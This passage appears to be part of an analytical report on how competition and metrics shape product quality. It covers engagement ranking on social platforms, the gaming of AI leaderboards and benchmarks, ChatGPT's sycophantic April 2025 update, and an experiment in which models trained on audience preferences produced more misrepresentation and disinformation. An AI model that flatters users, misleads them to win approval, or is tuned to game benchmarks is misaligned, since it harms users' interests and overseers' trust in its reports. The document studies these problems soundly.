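Demoting low-quality content can reduce engagement at first but increase it later. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a group without the change. Facebook tried the opposite, removing many quality terms, including those that demoted clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users.

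In both cases, a company that relied on a two-week test would have chosen the worse feed and lost activity. A monopolist using the same test would have made the same mistake. A company with rivals could benefit from correcting the mistake alone, so the fourth link in the competitive argument, that a company that corrects alone shrinks, is wrong for this part of the gap.

Short tests can also understate how much engagement a platform loses when it makes a correction. In a 2018 test of a mostly chronological feed, time spent on Facebook had fallen by only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the test ended. The examples in which better quality helped the business may also be unusually favourable, since companies have more reason to publicise changes that benefit both them and their users.

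Retention is still a metric, like the long-run measures that Christiano said far-sighted companies follow, so it gives a platform no reason to prevent harm that users don't notice or that falls on someone else. Even large changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too small for most experiments to detect. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be harmless to most viewers but not to someone with an eating disorder. A platform could therefore harm some users for years without its usual tests revealing it.

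Competition itself may make companies short-sighted, because a company losing users this quarter has less reason to wait two years for a benefit, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Twitter's ranking and what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

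The results below compare the engagement ranking with the chronological feed, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings normally vary:

| Rating | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
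| Whether the reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred Twitter's engagement ranking to the chronological feed overall, but they wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the company had little reason to see a problem if it looked only at time spent.

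Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, choosing the ten that person most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common in both feeds. Asking people what they want can therefore produce a calmer but more one-sided feed. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided.

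The study looked at Twitter at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also didn't test how much time people would spend on Twitter with the third feed, which would matter most to a company worried about losing users to TikTok.

### What students would pay for everyone to quit

People who dislike what a platform does to them can stop using it, so staying may suggest that they value it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They used real payments to find out how much money each student would require to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked how much each student would value having all participating students at their university deactivate together, which the researchers promised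 to arrange if they could recruit two-thirds of the university's students.

The average answers among users, in the working paper, were:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need to receive $59 | Would need to receive $47 |
| Everyone quitting, including the student | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |
| Users who would be better off without the platform | 64% | 48% |

A student who would refuse $50 to give up TikTok alone might therefore pay to get rid of it for everyone. Students most often said they still used the apps because they feared missing out. Much of the money they wanted for quitting alone was compensation for being left out while their friends stayed. Students without accounts were willing to pay even more for others to quit, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

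Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether the students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies. Users placed a large positive value on keeping those apps, even when everyone else would lose them too. A more serious doubt is whether students believed the mass deactivation would happen. They put the chance at about 45% on average for Instagram, but those who thought it more likely were even keener for everyone to quit. In the final version, published in the *American Economic Review*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) also conclude that the two platforms leave students worse off once the effect on non-users is included.

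This trap resembles the one facing a firm that corrects alone, but here it catches users. It could exist even if one company owned every platform. Competition may do little to free them, because a student who moves to a better app still misses whatever friends are doing on the old one. Companies can also profit from making absence more unpleasant, which keeps people using a product without improving it.

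### How TikTok changed its rivals' choices

The best account of how competition changed social platforms comes from an antitrust case against Meta. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of illegally keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), finding that the company competed with TikTok and YouTube. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports that Meta accounted for less than half of the time people spent on these apps.

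TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed that chose videos by predicting what would interest each viewer, whether or not the viewer knew their creators. The court found that TikTok soon put "enormous competitive pressure" on Meta, which copied its short-video format to keep users from leaving. Meta added its version, Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, friends' posts accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Over the previous two years, Reels' share of their time had more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

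TikTok wasn't the only cause. The court lists five others:

- More people had smartphones and kept up with friends in group chats.
- Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video.
- AI became better at picking videos.
- People's lists of friends went out of date.
- Fewer people wanted to post in public.

Without TikTok, Meta might still have moved towards showing users more videos from strangers, though probably more slowly. Meta, Twitter and YouTube were already ranking content by engagement before TikTok reached the United States. TikTok's rise is therefore good evidence that a rival can change a platform's product, but it can't explain why platforms began optimising for engagement.

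It is harder to say whether users lost anything. The FTC argued that showing fewer friends' posts made Meta's apps worse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the court saw the change as a response to consumer preferences. It also gave little weight to surveys showing low opinions of Meta because it thought they mainly reflected media coverage. Pixel Envy's blog post *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* questions whether Meta's experiments measured quality or just use. Bursztyn and colleagues' results are another reason for caution in inferring preferences from use, although they don't show that students would prefer the old Instagram full of friends' posts.

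The ruling also contains evidence that Meta has room to give up some engagement. Facebook users who saw no advertisements in an experiment spent 7% more time on the site, so Meta already trades some of users' time for advertising revenue. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos reduced watch time by only 0.5%, and only for a while. Meta also spent about $4 billion on Reels in a single year, so it can afford some corrections that reduce the time users spend, even if its shareholders would prefer that it not make them.

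### Juries and regulators on addictive design

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms after more than 40 hours of deliberation (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The case concerned a young woman who said the platforms had addicted her and harmed her health. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Mealey's, 2026).

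Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that Meta replied that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. Google said that YouTube, which it owns, was a streaming platform, not a social media site. Four months earlier, the court in the FTC case had found that YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram had nearly identical main features.

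The trial judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July. Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 was $161 billion, or about $6 million every 20 minutes, so the verdict matters more as a guide to what other juries might do than for its amount. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction* describes the next Los Angeles case, in which jury selection began on 28 October. Two plaintiffs are suing Meta and Snap over features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, which count how many days in a row two people have messaged each other.

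The European Union is trying to change the designs directly under its Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations breached the act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would allow a fine of about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them.

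In July, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) called for Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Meta already offered tools for limiting use, but the Commission found that people could easily dismiss them. Meta's own evidence suggests that defaults matter a great deal. According to a 2021 internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default.

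These findings are preliminary, and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) considers the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. In November, the Commission made a second preliminary finding against TikTok, over "rabbit holes" in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that fixing one platform's feed at a time won't be enough, because leading platforms share much of their design. He calls for binding rules.

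Competition is another reason to prefer common rules. If TikTok had to turn off infinite scroll a year before Instagram did, some of its users might scroll on Instagram instead, in which case TikTok would lose their time and they would be no better off.

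## AI developers competing on leaderboards and benchmarks

AI developers compete on public scores, as hospitals and schools do, but their customers can also test the product before committing. A law firm can give two AI models the same contract and compare the results, whereas a patient cannot try out two surgeons. Buyers should therefore be able to judge an AI model's quality better than parents can judge a tutoring company's. Buyers still rely on rankings because there are hundreds of models and testing them takes time.

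### How a model gets its rank

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. A leaderboard that covers several benchmarks either averages these scores or counts how often each model beats the others.

A voting leaderboard has no answer key. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a visitor types any question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that allows for the strength of each opponent. If one model scores *d* points more than another, it should win this share of their contests:

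share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51%. The best models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which is a lead of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place.

Hays and colleagues cite evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat these rankings as a credible sign of quality. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, add that benchmark winners gain downloads, citations and public trust. Higher-ranked models also get more use. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched Arena scores to traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and found that models within 150 points of the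 leader handled 70% of the text. But a better model would attract users even without a published ranking, so this doesn't show how many customers a model gains by moving up a few places.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena. They found that developers could test many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and publish a score for only one. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions and Google tested 10, while academic labs tested none.

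Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all identical, because each gets a different sample of votes. A rough calculation, which assumes evenly matched opponents with settled scores, gives the expected gain in points:

| Identical versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

If places on the leaderboard are three points apart, entering 27 identical versions of a model, with 3,000 votes each, would move a developer up about four places. Singh and colleagues saw the same effect when they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between.

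*The Leaderboard Illusion* also simulates versions that differ in quality, but it gives inconsistent estimates of the gain: about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the figure in the table, and said the gain disappears as new votes come in.

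LMArena also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. But Hays and colleagues report that Arena doesn't allow ties, so a difference due to chance can still move a model up the leaderboard.

New votes remove the luck, but a developer still benefits from having picked the version that Arena's voters like best. LMArena sees this as an advantage of testing because it helps developers find their best models. Whether this is an advantage depends on how well a quick vote between two answers reflects a model's usefulness. Simon Willison, a software blogger, complained that hiding the other versions' scores encourages developers to game the system and makes it harder to see how well they are building useful models.

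Developers also receive data from Arena on what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19% of this data and OpenAI 20%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 30%. This is partly because Arena shows its best models more often, which LMArena says gives visitors a better experience.

To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of it they used. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

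LMArena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had graded the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't show how far a model would rise on Arena itself. The experiment still shows that training can greatly improve one metric while leaving another almost unchanged.

LMArena denied favouring large developers. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and testing was open to everyone, as capacity allowed. It also planned to mark a released model's score as "provisional" until the model collected 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

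### Llama 4

Meta ran its 27 private tests just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. An experimental version of one model, tuned for conversation, took second place on Arena, but Meta released a different version for download. When Arena added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

In an interview that Branford and Kraft quote, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta's high rank therefore belonged to a model that customers could not get. People could discover this by running the released model themselves, but nursing-home families have no similar way to check a home's record of falls.

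### Entering near-copies

A developer can benefit from luck without private testing by openly entering several copies of the same model, or versions too similar to tell apart. Hays and colleagues, who studied this strategy, call the advantage a "lottery ticket" effect because each copy gets its own chance of a lucky run of votes.

Suppose ten developers each enter one equally good model, each with a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. If all ten do the same, each is back at 10%, and the operator has to spread its votes over 50 models. As with the teachers who all cram in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the developers gain nothing on average, but any developer that stops alone falls behind.

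Hays and colleagues also ran simulations using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026. Some models rose seven or more places when their developer added a single copy. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes, such as coding. The simulations assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so the advantage comes only from the limited number of votes.

One proposed remedy is for each developer to rank its own models in advance. If a model then scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the leaderboard lowers the higher score. A developer that submits two identical copies must rank one above the other before it knows which will be lucky, so the second copy no longer helps. Developers could still have reasons to misreport their rankings. For example, a company might rank its open-weight model first so that another model's unlucky score can't lower the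 open-weight model's score.

### How many tests a developer would have to train on

A developer can cheat on a fixed benchmark by training its model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place. The number depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines the results.

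Suppose a model averages 70% across the 57 subjects of MMLU and the leader averages 80%. To catch up, the model needs 570 more percentage points, summed across subjects. If it scores 40% in ten subjects, and training on the test questions would raise those scores to 100%, it would gain 600 points and pass the leader.

A leaderboard can instead use the mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats in each subject. A jump from 40% to 100% then counts for no more than just overtaking the best rival in that subject, so the developer has to cheat more widely. The median model would need to train on this many tests:

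| Benchmark | Tests | Under a plain average | Under mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 24 | 13 | 22 |

A model can sometimes reach first place on a leaderboard by training on only a few of its tests. In the MMLU data, 14% of the 22 models could do so by training on five subjects or fewer when ranked by a plain average, compared with 5% when ranked by mean win rate. But for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the figures were about 1% and 0.5% of 4,507 models.

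Gordienko and colleagues deliberately make cheating easy by assuming that training on a test produces a perfect score and doesn't harm results on other tests. A real cheater would probably have to train on more tests. Mean win rate also has a drawback, since a model's score can change when other models are added or removed. Partly for this reason, HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, used average scores for its 2025 leaderboard, although averages are easier to manipulate.

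Outsiders can rarely check what a developer trained on. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI, and then used it to promote its o3 model. Both organisations kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced o3, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Customers had no way to know whether OpenAI kept that promise, though this doesn't show that it broke it.

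### Do all developers end up making the same model?

If every developer chases the same ranking, they might all neglect the same things. Raman and colleagues tested part of this worry. In their model, each developer divides its investment between capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and chooses the amounts that maximise

payoff = average chance of winning against rivals − cost of investment

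The average covers every rival and every capability, with more weight on the capabilities that count for more in the ranking. Developers differ in how much they get out of an investment. If they are equally good at improving everything, they can all end up with the same mix of strengths. But if each of two developers gets four times as much from investing in its own speciality as the other would, each can do best by putting all its money into that speciality, even though both face the same ranking.

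Developers appear to keep some distinct strengths. Raman and colleagues used Arena's scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. They checked whether each developer did better or worse in a category than its overall strength would predict. In 29 of 104 cases, the answer was the same in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was always relatively strong in creative writing. Coin tosses would almost never produce so many consistent results, although some of the consistency may come from developers keeping the same top model for more than one quarter. Specialisation increased at first and then declined.

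Over the same period, developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next release improved by about 4.8 points more. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. OpenRouter's users also spread their work across more developers.

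This weighs against the concern that leaderboards would leave users with a single kind of model. But Raman and colleagues can't show that the rankings caused any of what they found, and Arena measures all eight of their categories. Developers could differ in coding and creative writing while all neglecting something that voters don't notice. A crowded ranking also makes gaming more rewarding, because a few extra points move a model up more places.

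### Does rank still track worth?

Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of benchmark results.

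*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average in an earlier round in October. It gives several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work, including that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

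But Epoch's October test had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, and another employer might reach a different verdict. Results can also vary widely between kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, but called it bad at software engineering. An overall score can hide such differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index but three points behind on its software engineering benchmarks. A buyer who wants help with software could therefore choose the wrong model by looking only at the overall score.

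Developers and evaluators can correct some of these problems by measuring what they had left out, such as wrong guesses. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. On a benchmark that counts only correct answers, it scores 60 if it responds "I don't know" to the others and 70 if it guesses, but guessing also produces 30 wrong answers, which users may believe. If the benchmark also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lower the model's score from 60 to 40.

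Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, now publishes how often each model guesses when it can't answer a question correctly. Buyers who care about this can compare models, and competition may push the rates down. But a model can lower its rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly, so buyers also need to look at its accuracy.

Benchmarks also need checking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch had reviewed eight more, verifying one and finding three flawed. It couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published.

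### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

A score can also lose its value without any cheating or flaw in the test. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about AI companies' push to solve famous open problems. The declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A mathematician who solved a famous problem usually had to find new ideas to do it. Other mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook.

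AI can now solve such problems much faster than people can absorb the solutions. The medallists complain that companies often rush to announce results without properly explaining the new methods or citing earlier work. They fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers could damage the field, since mathematicians also use open problems to train students.

Competition could explain the rush. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein studied rushed their work because the first team to publish got much of the credit, and an AI company that spends six months on a clear explanation may see a rival announce the result first. The declaration doesn't test this explanation or measure whether understanding has declined.

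More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed, including Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, who explained publicly why he hadn't signed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. They would need time and a reason to do this, and a company that helps them gets little credit for it on a list of solved problems.

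## AI systems tuned to win users, customers and votes

AI developers compete on public rankings and, like social platforms, run A/B tests to see which version of a chatbot users prefer. Companies and election campaigns can also train a model on whatever wins over their audience. In these settings, people often can't tell whether what they read is accurate or good for them.

The best-documented case is ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In early 2023, OpenAI began to track how often people used ChatGPT. This was controversial at the company, where researchers had cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

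### The update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring the model's answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April update to GPT-4o, then the default model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests.

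Engineers made many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred one version's answers, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users too lavishly.

Accounts differ on how clear the team's warning was. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't include a sycophancy test, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

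OpenAI released HH on 25 April because the users who tried it had liked it. People immediately complained about its absurd flattery, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within three days. The company then promised to block future launches if testers had serious doubts, even when A/B tests looked good.

Neither account suggests that a rival forced OpenAI to release HH. A monopolist relying on the same A/B test could have made the same mistake. This is also true of the short tests that misled social platforms. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly because users could see the flattery.

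The rollback was also incomplete. OpenAI returned to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, considered too sycophantic as well. That version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

### Harm that daily use did not reveal

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. The company had estimated, from a sample of conversations, that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them may have been ill already, so the estimate doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed.

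OpenAI had some warning that heavy use could be a bad sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, but the finding still points to a weakness in daily use as a metric. Daily use rises both when people find ChatGPT helpful and when they become dependent on it.

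The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after learning how badly some users had been affected.

### A safer model and a growth target

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a child safety group, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

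Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o immediately, but it kept the model for paying customers after protests (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again.

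This message is the strongest evidence in the ChatGPT case for the claim that a company will shrink if it fixes such a problem and its rivals don't. A senior manager believed that the safer product was less appealing and that competition made this urgent. But the reports don't show that OpenAI lost users because GPT-5 was safer, or that it removed safeguards to meet the target. An update that October was meant to make ChatGPT better at recognising distress.

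Altman declared a "code red" on 1 December, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Gemini had reached 650 million monthly users in October, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Google's advantages did not require a more flattering chatbot. Goldman attributes its momentum to strong benchmark results and growing user numbers, and notes that Google put Gemini 3 straight into products with billions of users.

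OpenAI delayed its advertising plans so that staff could work on improving ChatGPT. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, presented the code red as an ordinary way of "forcing company focus", according to Fortune (2025).

Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman's memo also called for "better use of user signals" and for a place at the top of the Arena leaderboard. This worried people because of how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. The company had used users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices became popular but improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Tangermann expected the new push to make ChatGPT more sycophantic. That was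 possible, but user signals also reveal real mistakes, and the effect depends on what else OpenAI rewards.

### After GPT-4o

OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, or about 100,000 people by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate. That figure understates GPT-4o's appeal, because people who didn't pay couldn't choose it. OpenAI pointed those who missed its manner to settings in newer models that control warmth and enthusiasm. These settings may let the company offer a friendly tone without encouraging false beliefs, although a user could still find a warm answer more convincing than it should be.

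Some later safety work seems to have had little effect on popularity. In 2026, OpenAI gave its default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, summaries of safety-related context. OpenAI's measure of safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In everyday chats, internal tests found no meaningful difference in user preference. A company can make this kind of correction even if its competitors don't, because it improves rare conversations and hardly changes the rest.

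*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in October Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas of ChatGPT for Teens. A year earlier, the group had considered GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, but a safer product can still be unsuitable for children. Also in October, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. Some users say the flattery is as bad as ever, but the reporter who ran five tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* disagreed.

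### Training models to win over an audience

A laboratory experiment can show more directly what happens when a model learns from an audience's choices. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

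For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, who commented on the messages and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model in one of two ways. One method taught it to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages in which it found some:

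| Harmful content | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
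| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while disinformation in them fell by up to 29%.

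Percentage increases can make small changes look large. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, but only from about 9 to 15 pitches out of 1,024, so chance may explain much of the increase. The 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is more convincing, because the number of posts rose from about 17 to 49.

It's less clear that the models won by deceiving people. When Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57%, it won 50.1% of contests against its untrained self, so the false claims brought almost no extra sales. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that raised Llama's sales most, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

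El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches from the untrained Llama and from the version trained on winners and comments. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% success rate with the simulated audience. The training added misrepresentation to only 0.3% of pitches, so even if every one of those turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for 0.3 of the roughly 6 percentage points gained. A seller could discard the misleading pitches it detected and keep nearly all of the benefit.

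Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 3.1 percentage points and the success rate by 7.5, so false claims could explain up to two-fifths of the gain.

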